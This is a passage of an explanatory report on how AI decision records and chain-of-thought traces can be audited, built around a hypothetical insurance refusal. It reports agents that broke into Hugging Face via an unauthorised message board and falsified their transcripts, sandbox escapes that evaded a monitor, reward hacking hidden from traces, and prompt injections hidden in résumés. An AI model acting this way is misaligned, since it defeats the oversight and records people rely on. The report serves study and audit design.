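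Bouzoukas allows organisations to protect sensitive data through restricted access, redaction or structured summaries, provided that reviewers can still trace and verify the evidence. In the home-care file, a clerk might reasonably black out the sentence about the daughter because it contains personal information about someone other than the claimant, but this would remove the one fact reviewers need to identify the error. Letting a reviewer read the full file under a duty of confidentiality would be safer.

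### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them. The heaviest duties concern systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The list includes systems that decide who qualifies for public care benefits. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for private life and health insurance, but the home-care insurer's claims system might fall outside it.

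Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people from a distance by features such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't specify which events are relevant. It doesn't mention instructions or reasoning traces.

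Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Six months may be too short for someone who spends that long on an internal appeal before going to court. The Act also requires a period suited to the system's purpose, which the insurer could reasonably read as the time a claimant has to challenge the decision. Data protection law may limit how long the logs can be kept.

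None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For the uses in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

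A person affected by a decision has a separate right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used in critical infrastructure, and has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. The person must also consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

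The Omnibus did not postpone this right. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which sets later dates for the chapter on high-risk systems and keeps the general date for everything not listed separately. *Article 86* has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the first logging duties. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system also doesn't start until December 2027, so some people won't know there is anything to ask about.

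It's unclear how much protection the right gives in the meantime. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk also don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems may weaken the right too, because its wording covers the whole Act, not only the logging duties. Someone refused by a private company that installed its system in 2026 and never redesigned it might have no right to an explanation under the Act.

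### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a stronger claim when a decision is fully automated. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, described in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian phone company had turned a customer down after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her automatically. She had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not told her enough, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

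The CJEU held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise or intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

In the home-care case, an explanation of that last kind would be very damaging to the insurer: "We would have paid if your daughter did not lift you out of bed." The claimant could see that something was wrong without knowing anything about language models. But to say this honestly, the insurer would have to change the fact about the daughter's help and run the claim again, preferably several times, on the same model with the same instructions and policy. It can do so only if it recorded which model, instructions and policy it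 used, and the model is still available.

The word "actually" also matters, because the Court asked for an account of what the organisation did at the time. An employee could read the woman's file in September and write a sensible-looking justification for the refusal, but this would be a new argument for the decision.

Reviewers and the people affected by a decision need different things from the same record. CDBF, a Swiss site on financial law, reports that the Vienna court thought the customer should receive at least the data processed, the mathematical formula behind her score and the specific values that went into it. An expert reviewer would want all of these, but most customers would learn more from a sentence about what would have changed the result.

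Under the same ruling, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The insurer therefore can't refuse access just by claiming secrecy, but the procedure works only for information that the insurer has.

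### Why the organisation often lacks the evidence

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) observes that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence for it. The company using the system, its software vendor, the server operator and the model developer may all have contributed to the decision. The software that connects a business to an AI service often logs inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, or the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result. These are largely the same items the home-care insurer could not find.

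The AI Act doesn't fully close this gap. Providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the home-care insurer buys its claims system from a software company that rents a language model from a third company, the insurer and the software company may both lack control of the model's records. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that this division of roles is typical once a model is in use, and lists a deployer lying about which model it is running among the risks. An outside reviewer may therefore need the company that ran the model to confirm which version was used.

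Some of the gaps come from ordinary carelessness. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most medium-sized companies have policies on keeping records but often can't show that these policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

The reasoning trace is harder to obtain. Anthropic and OpenAI give their customers only a summary of it, and customers can't recover the original by keeping better records. An insurer that uses these models has three options, but none fully replaces the original trace.

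The insurer can request the summary every time, store it and label it clearly. This costs little, but a summary may omit the phrase that contains the error. Alternatively, the insurer can run an open model such as gpt-oss on its own machines and keep the raw trace, but it then has to operate the model itself and accept any difference in quality.

The third option is to make reasons part of the output. For each of the five activities, the insurer could require the model to give the relevant passage in the file, the policy wording and a yes or no. The entry for moving between bed and chair would have to cover the daughter's lifting, and a reviewer could compare that entry with the policy. A list like this is much quicker to check than a trace. But the model writes it for a reader, and it may differ from the reasoning that led to the decision. An insurer that chooses this option should still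 store the summary, since a conflict between the summary and the list would be worth investigating.

Outside investigators can sometimes negotiate more access than customers get. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three of them read raw traces on its premises.

### Complete, unaltered and readable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

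The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. Few outsiders have had so much access to a model's reasoning, but the record still had problems. A usable record must be complete, unaltered and readable, and the investigation shows that a record can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

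**Completeness.** Wijk and colleagues planned to stay two days and at first worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, which tends to miss agents that used the message board without joining the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The larger set considerably changed the investigators' understanding. For instance, they learned only then that a recurring term in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a joint project, was an agent's name.

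To estimate how much was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps and some broke off early, so they captured only a little over 90 per cent of that activity. A sample of 100 gives a rough estimate. If 92 of the messages had been found, for example, the true share could plausibly have been between about 85 and 96 per cent.

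The method worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, and missing files can't be found by looking only at the files that exist. The home-care insurer could similarly draw 100 refusal letters from its outgoing post and check whether each has a full decision record.

The transcripts also showed only roughly when each agent started and stopped, not when it took each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these times within its limits on time and computing power, so the investigators estimated them. Someone reconstructing how hundreds of agents influenced each other needs to know which acted first, but for a single insurance claim, the order of a few events may be enough.

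**Integrity.** About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, and the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy of the message board in any important way, but could not rule it out. They saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, but had to rely on its assurance that it had not.

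A system under review should therefore be unable to change its own record. Its operator can send each entry, as it occurs, to storage that the system cannot reach. To guard against later changes by people, the operator can also compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and deposit it with an outsider. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file has not changed since the fingerprint was computed. If an entry was false from the start, a reviewer can discover this only by comparing it with another source.

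The home-care model is much less likely to tamper with anything, since its two tools can only read documents. The insurer's staff are a more realistic concern. After a complaint, an employee might correct the instructions or tidy up a note without meaning to mislead anyone, and so destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

**Readability.** Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, or around 50 hours of reading. The three investigators could each have read about one such transcript in their six days. They instead gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript.

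These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and sometimes wrong. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand but had to rely heavily on analysts they considered unreliable, and some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. They also believed they could not have investigated the incident in the available time without AI. Even short extracts were hard to interpret, because a message or a line of reasoning often made sense only to someone who knew what the agent had done before.

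A record can thus be nearly complete and still be unreadable in practice. Dun & Bradstreet's customer would have had a similar problem on a smaller scale if the agency had sent her its algorithm. Shortening the record, as reasoning summaries do, makes it easier to read but removes evidence. An organisation can keep the evidence and still make it readable by adding a short guide to the full record, with a reference for each statement to the passage that supports it. For the home-care claim, the guide could fit on one page. The reviewer would read it first and open the nurse's assessment or the policy wherever something looked doubtful.

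How complete a record is also depends on who is reading it and what they want to know. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added. The questions excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the transcripts could be nearly complete for the agreed questions and still contain little evidence about either topic. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers of the public version have to trust that statement because they can't compare the paraphrases with the original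 traces.

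## Whether the written reasoning shows how the decision was reached

Even when the record is complete, the trace alone doesn't establish why the model refused the home-care claim. It contains the words "already covered", but a reviewer can't conclude from the trace alone that the model refused the claim because it disregarded the daughter's help.

A reviewer can make three claims about the reasons in a trace. The first is justification, which means that the reasons, if true, would support the decision. A reviewer can check this by reading the trace alongside the file and the policy. The home-care refusal fails this check because the policy doesn't exclude needs that a relative meets.

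A decision depends on the written reasons if it would change when the facts behind them changed. To test this, someone has to change a fact and run the system again, because reading the reasoning can't show it.

Causation means that the written reasoning produced the decision. A language model calculates each word from a very large number of internal values, and much of that calculation never appears as text. The model could reach a refusal while processing the file and then write reasons that fit the refusal.

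Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose a model refuses nearly every claimant over 75 and then cites whichever policy ground fits best. If a 79-year-old woman needs help only with bathing, and the policy requires that she need help with two activities, the stated ground justifies the refusal. But the model would also have refused her if she had needed help with all five. Another model might count the activities correctly without writing anything, decide, and then write out a matching count. Its decision would depend on the facts in the trace, but writing the trace would have played no part in the decision.

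### Faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers use two terms for how far a trace can be trusted. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a given property of the model's behaviour. Yan and Hewitt draw the same distinction in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, uses "monitorability" more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), to cover whatever an overseer can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, as well as from its trace.

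A trace can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, the home-care model might always decide before it writes, but use the phrase "already covered" in exactly the cases where it has disregarded a relative's help. The phrase would not influence the decision, but a clerk could find every affected claim by searching for it.

A trace can also be faithful but unreadable. A model might work through a claim in a private shorthand, such as "b1 d0 e0 t0 m-cv → 1 → n", in which every symbol corresponds to a step that affected the decision. A claims officer couldn't tell from that trace that the model had disregarded the daughter.

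Monitorability also depends on what the reader is looking for. The original trace makes the mistake about the daughter easy to find, but it contains nothing about whether the claimant's age affected the result.

Monitorability is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can compare a reader's predictions with what the model did. Tests of faithfulness are indirect because nobody has a full account of a large model's internal calculations to compare with the written reasoning.

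### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, a researcher asks a model a question, then repeats the question with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint. The result is the share of influenced answers whose traces mention the hint. Because models sometimes change their answers by chance, a careful test also measures how often they switch to C without a hint.

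In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but the study made it hard to treat written reasoning as a full list of what influenced an answer.

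Von Arx and Deng at METR replied later that year that traces can be highly informative even when they are unfaithful in this sense. When a hint gives away the answer, a model can use it without writing anything. When hints took several steps to decode, the models had to decode them in writing, and their traces nearly always revealed this. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

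This defence of traces is weakest for routine decisions. A current model can probably count five activities and compare the total with two easily without writing anything down, so the home-care trace may be optional in the way that worried Chen's group. A reviewer would have better grounds for trusting the trace from a complicated fraud investigation.

The hint test can also prove that a trace left out something that mattered, but it can't prove that a trace is complete, because a trace that mentions the hint may still omit other factors. Yan and Hewitt add that planted hints can make monitoring look easier than it is, since a monitor can succeed just by spotting the same phrase in the question and the trace.

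### Cutting or altering the trace

A second kind of test changes the written reasoning. The researcher stops the model partway through its trace, or deletes the trace, and makes it answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the missing text was probably not needed. The researcher can also insert an error, such as changing "one activity" to "three activities", and let the model continue. If the model then approves the claim, the written count had some influence on the decision.

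A third version rewords the trace while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match these tests to three ways a trace can be unfaithful. Planted hints can expose reasons that a model made up after settling on the answer. Cutting parts of the trace or inserting errors helps when a model needs to produce text to think, but the words don't describe what it is calculating. Rewording the trace can expose a hidden code. No single test catches all three, so they want developers to publish a set of results instead of one faithfulness score.

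The small models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on unrelated traces came close to the second possibility, since they mostly answered correctly while writing irrelevant reasoning.

If inserting an error into a model's reasoning trace doesn't change its answer, the model may not be using the trace, or it may have corrected the error, as a good reasoner would. This test requires the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy, so an insurer that receives only reasoning summaries can't run it.

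### Changing one fact in the home-care claim

The changed-input test is the most useful for a reviewer because it needs neither the raw trace nor access to the model's internals. The reviewer changes one fact in the file, runs the system again, and checks whether the decision and the reasons change together.

The reviewer replaces the sentence in the nurse's assessment about the daughter's lifting with a statement that the woman can't get from bed to chair unless someone lifts her, and that nobody is available to do so. The doctor's letter, the policy, the instructions and the model version stay the same. If the letter also mentions the daughter, the reviewer has to change that too, or the model will work from a file that contradicts itself.

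Under the policy, the insurer should pay in both versions, because the woman needs another person's physical help with two activities in each. The model may respond to the new version in several ways.

| Result without the daughter's help | What the reviewer can infer |
|---|---|
| The model pays, and counts both bathing and moving | The refusal depended on the daughter's help, and the original trace pointed to the right fact |
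| The model pays, but its reasons don't mention moving | The refusal depended on the daughter's help, but the trace is a poor guide to why |
| The model refuses on a new ground | Something other than the stated reason may be keeping the refusal in place |
| The model refuses and still writes "already covered" | The model has overlooked the changed fact, or the phrase is a habit |

One run of each version isn't enough, because the model's answers vary from run to run. The reviewer might run each version 20 times and find 19 refusals when the file mentions the daughter's help and 1 when it doesn't. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. If the counts were 12 and 9, the reviewer would need many more runs before concluding anything.

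A change that shouldn't affect the decision serves as a control. If the reviewer changes the daughter to a son and the number of refusals drops from 19 to 8, the model is sensitive to irrelevant details, and the first result becomes harder to interpret.

The test can also miss a flaw when a decision has two independent grounds. For example, if the doctor had expected recovery within six weeks, the model would refuse on duration alone, with or without the daughter's help. A reviewer who looked only at the decision would conclude that her help made no difference. The reviewer can avoid this mistake by also comparing the reasons, or by first changing the six weeks to four months.

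Statistical scores are simpler to test because the same inputs give the same score every time. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces a person's sex, race or age group with that of the group that does best, recalculates the score and flags the decision if it flips. This takes two calculations per decision. Barach first tried measuring what share of the score came from these characteristics, but that measure did worse than chance at identifying the decisions that flipped. Whether a characteristic changes a decision depends on how close the person is to the cut-off, as well as on how much it changes the score. Someone far below the cut-off stays below it even after regaining many points lost to age, but a single point can decide the outcome for someone just below it.

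Even a clear result on the changed-input test doesn't prove that the written reasoning caused the decision, because a model that counts the activities silently and writes its reasons afterwards would pass every time.

### What a hiring audit found

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used changed inputs on a larger scale, testing how four open-weight models screened 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. Each job had one basic résumé with all the required qualifications and 14 variants, which either lacked one to three of these or had one to three additional preferred qualifications. The models assessed each résumé 20 times. Human experts who compared pairs of résumés agreed with the intended ranking about 80 per cent of the time.

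The models' decisions often did not follow the evidence. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a résumé, DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted it less often in 12 of the 14 jobs and GPT-OSS-120B in 11, but MiniMax-M3 did so in only five and Nemotron-3-Ultra in two. Scores out of 100 were much more responsive, falling in all 14 jobs for three of the models and in 13 for MiniMax-M3.

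One software job shows how both results can be true. MiniMax gave the basic résumé an average score of 72 with the three required qualifications and 59.5 without them, but shortlisted both versions every time. A reviewer who saw only the decisions would have concluded that the missing qualifications made no difference, although the scores indicate that they affected the model's assessment.

Roy and colleagues also asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The models detected between 26 per cent (MiniMax) and 87 per cent (DeepSeek) of missing required qualifications. An employer that stored MiniMax's list as the reasons for its decision would therefore often have a record crediting the applicant with qualifications that weren't on the résumé.

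In another experiment, Roy and colleagues added requests meant to influence the model's decision without changing the applicant's qualifications. Some requests came from staff with no authority to make exceptions, and others were instructions hidden in a résumé. The researchers compared the model's assessments with and without the request in 2,191 cases where its original decision went against the request. The decision reversed in 93 cases, and in all 93 the justification had a new problem, such as a contradiction with the résumé. A new problem appeared in only eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same.

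The 93 out of 93 result is less surprising than it looks, because the applicant's qualifications had not changed. If the first decision was right, they could hardly justify the opposite one. How the new justifications looked matters more to a reviewer. In one example, the model changed a rejection to a shortlisting, changed its finding on the required qualifications from "not met" to "met", and wrote an explanation to match. Anyone who read only the second assessment would have seen a decision that agreed with its reasons, and would have had to open the résumé to see the problem.

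Roy and colleagues tested whether decisions, reasons, résumés and permissions were consistent with each other. They say this audit does not establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation. An employer or insurer can run the same kind of audit on its own system, but it would have the same limit.

### Measuring what a reader can detect

The standard measure of monitorability comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). An AI model acting as the monitor reads traces and flags those it classifies as having a certain property. Its score is the share of traces with the property that it flags, multiplied by the share of traces without the property that it passes. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the first group and passes 80 per cent of the second scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it passes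 nothing, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

Guan and colleagues use three kinds of evaluation. The first changes the input, as the hint test does, and measures whether the monitor can detect the effect on the reasoning. The second uses problems with known solution methods and checks whether the model followed a valid one. In the third, the monitor predicts something about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

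OpenAI reported in an introduction to this work that reading traces can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than watching only a model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI organisations, also recommended the method, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Outsiders can now repeat many of the measurements because Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the code for the score in April 2026, with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

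### Five conditions for learning from a trace

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions. If one fails, the conditions after it don't help much. For each condition, they propose an indicator that developers should publish.

| Condition | How it can fail | Proposed indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons in internal values that never become text | Access to raw traces and details of the model's architecture for qualified outsiders |
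| People can read it | The text drifts into shorthand or invented usage | An average readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| It is faithful | The model writes its reasons afterwards, or the words don't reflect the calculation | Results from a set of faithfulness tests, before and after the later stages of training |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or a plausible argument misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
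| The trace adds something to what the actions reveal | The trace contains too little, or watching actions works just as well | The difference in detection with and without the trace |

They chose these five indicators from 21 candidates by scoring each for usefulness and practicality, and they don't claim the list is complete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of the indicators, and together they have published all five, but no single company has. The companies also measure the indicators differently, so a customer can't use the figures to rank their models.

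The chain is about harmful behaviour by AI agents, but it also works for errors in ordinary decisions if "harmful behaviour" is replaced with "flawed reasoning". The home-care insurer has trouble with the first condition because its provider sends only summaries. Without raw traces, the insurer can't measure readability or faithfulness either, so it has to rely on what the provider publishes.

An insurer can test whether the written reasoning it receives, even if only a summary, helps reviewers find errors. It could take 100 old claims, half of them with known errors, and give one group of reviewers the file, the policy and the decision, and a second group the same material plus the summary. If both groups find the same number of errors, the summary isn't helping. If the second group finds fewer, the summary may be doing harm, because a fluent account can lead reviewers to accept the model's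 reading of the file.

### Models that need to write less

Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that several of these conditions are weakening. OpenAI reported in September that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are much less monitorable than those of its earlier models, and that the model can complete far more tasks without a trace. Lower monitorability means that the traces contain less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though the company still describes the traces as legible and informative.

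AISI found the same trend in models from more than one company. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Some of the figures appear in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The times are estimates of difficulty, and results in mathematics may not carry over to insurance. Still, if a model can do that much without writing, a reviewer shouldn't assume that it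 needed a paragraph of text to count five activities.

Watching a model's actions alone is not a safe substitute for reading its reasoning. AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

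In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how much a model can do without a written reasoning trace and how well it can control what it writes in one. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without a trace, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models had written, could increase control over the trace. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither ability directly measures monitorability, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

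draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link between predicting text and reasoning without writing. Predicting text better is also the main aim of a model's initial training, so developers can't easily give it up in order to keep traces informative.

A model's control over its written reasoning matters because a model that can leave out a topic on request might also leave it out when it would expose a problem. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of such control as reassuring. By September, the company was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than earlier models. In AISI's tests, recent models were also better at omitting specified content when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over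 tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models omit content without being told to.

The earlier reassurance may also have rested partly on a habit in how models begin their reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that two open models began almost every trace with "Okay", regardless of their instructions about how to write it. When the researchers blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as opening words, one model's average score for following such instructions rose from 0.08 to 0.25 out of 1. Also giving the model an example of a compliant trace raised the score to 0.49.

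These gains came mainly from instructions to add something or change the style, such as numbering each sentence. Leaving information out seems to be a separate ability. Across 12 models, those better at adding and restyling tended to be easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out were often harder to monitor. A single "control" score would hide this difference.

### Why rewarding good-looking traces can backfire

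In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends partly on the written reasoning, the model can improve its score by reasoning better or by writing reasoning that merely looks better.

Suppose a coding model earns one point when its program passes the tests. Cheating always passes, while an honest attempt passes 40 per cent of the time and so earns 0.4 points on average. To discourage cheating, the developers deduct 0.8 points whenever the trace mentions it. Cheating openly now earns only 0.2 points, less than an honest attempt, but cheating without mentioning it still earns the full point, so training favours leaving it out of the trace. Davies and Bearman warn of this pressure, and Yan and Hewitt cite several experiments in which training against a monitor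 made traces less informative.

Yan and Hewitt's own experiments show that traces can lose information even when nobody scores them. They trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two answers that people liked equally and earned more for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. The third task rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. After training, the models did what the reward favoured 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent for models trained on the correct reward.

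The reasoning traces rarely showed how the decision was reached. Models wrote about staying within the word limit and then produced answers up to three times too long. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18 per cent of the offending cases. Its average score for telling the two groups of models apart was 0.17, below the 0.25 a coin toss would score, mainly because it missed so many cases. A likely explanation is that models write about what the prompt asks for, while training changes what they do.

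If an insurer trained its model on past decisions, and its staff had tended to refuse claimants who lived with relatives, the model could easily learn to do the same while producing careful written reasoning about the policy.

Some of the damage seems reversible. Yan and Hewitt used another model to describe what the reward favoured, and put that description in the prompt during training. The real aim then appeared in the traces much more often ("We need to produce buggy solution"), and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a trace to keep as much information as possible about the output. This training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, and also made monitors better at predicting the behaviour of undamaged models.

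These results complicate the case for rewarding sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that step-by-step feedback can improve the reasoning a model writes, but the improved text may no longer reflect what decides the answer. If the home-care insurer used its reviewers' scores to train the model, the model might learn to write "one qualifying activity" instead of "already covered" while still refusing the same claims. The insurer would then lose the phrase that made the error visible. It would be safer to keep those scores out of training and to repeat the changed-input tests after every update.

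### What a review may say when faithfulness is unknown

A reviewer usually won't know how accurately the written reasoning reflects the way the decision was reached, but can still report useful findings if they claim no more than the evidence supports.

After reading the trace, the file and the policy, the reviewer of the home-care claim can write: "The recorded reason for refusal is that the claimant's daughter already covers one of her needs. The policy does not allow refusal on that ground." Both sentences are true whether or not the written reasoning produced the decision. They are enough to reopen the claim, because the insurer has no valid reason on record for refusing it.

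After the reruns, the reviewer can add: "The system refused this claim in 19 of 20 runs when the file mentioned the daughter's help, and in 1 of 20 when it did not." This supports the conclusion that the refusal depended on her help, which is what the claimant most needs to know. If nobody has rerun the claim, the reviewer should write that nobody has tested whether the refusal depended on her help.

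A reviewer who writes "The model refused because it believed the daughter's help was sufficient" overstates the evidence by treating a phrase in the trace as the cause of the refusal and attributing to the model a belief that none of these tests can confirm.

A reviewer can conclude less from a trace with no faults than from a faulty one. The reviewer may write that the recorded reasons support the decision, but not that nothing else influenced it, because the hint studies found that traces often omit an influence. A trace that doesn't mention the claimant's age, for example, doesn't show that her age played no part. If someone suspects it did, the reviewer can change her age from 79 to 59 in the file and run the claim again, or compare refusal rates for older and younger people with similar needs.

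The reviewer should also state whether they read a raw trace, a summary or a list of reasons that the model wrote for the insurer. If the summary of the home-care claim leaves out the daughter, the reviewer can accurately report "no error found in the summary", but "no error found in the reasoning" would be false.

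## Criteria for good reasoning, and how to write them as a checklist or rubric

A reviewer who finds a fault in a trace should be able to say what kind it is, because the remedy depends on the kind. The insurer has to look at how documents reach the model if it misread the nurse's assessment, and at the instructions if it applied the wrong test. Seven qualities cover most of what a reviewer needs to check.

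| Quality | Meaning | A failure in a home-care claim |
|---|---|---|
| True premises | The facts that the reasoning starts from are correct | The trace has the claimant eating alone, but the nurse wrote that someone feeds her |
| Valid steps | Each conclusion follows from what came before | The trace finds a need for help with bathing and dressing, then counts one activity |
| Relevance | Each consideration bears on the question | The trace counts the claimant's savings against her |
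| Sufficient evidence | The evidence is strong enough for the conclusion | The trace concludes that she dresses alone because the nurse didn't mention dressing |
| Alternatives considered | The reasoning deals with other plausible readings of the evidence | The doctor wrote "about three months", and the trace takes this as under 90 days without considering that it could be over |
| Stated uncertainty | The reasoning is no more certain than the evidence allows | The doctor wrote that she "may" need help until June, and the trace has her needing it until June |
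| Authorised rule applied | The reasoning uses the rule that governs the decision, in the version in force | The trace requires three activities, as the policy did before its last revision |

A valid argument can still have a false premise, so validity and truth are separate criteria. Few everyday decisions rest on strict validity. For example, a doctor's letter can't prove that a need will last four months, but it is sufficient evidence under a policy that requires only a doctor's opinion that it will.

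The trace for the refused claim fails on the last quality, because "already covered" isn't the policy's test. Paying only for unmet needs might be a sensible way to share out a limited budget, but the model had no authority to apply that rule.

A reviewer could equally call the daughter's help an irrelevant consideration. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria researchers use into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and note that one step can fail several. Counting failed criteria is therefore a poor way to count the errors in a trace.

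### Fluency, length and confidence

None of the seven qualities depends on good prose. The sentence about the daughter is wrong even though it is as clear as the rest of the trace. Length is also a weak sign of good reasoning, because the extra text may be either checking or repetition.

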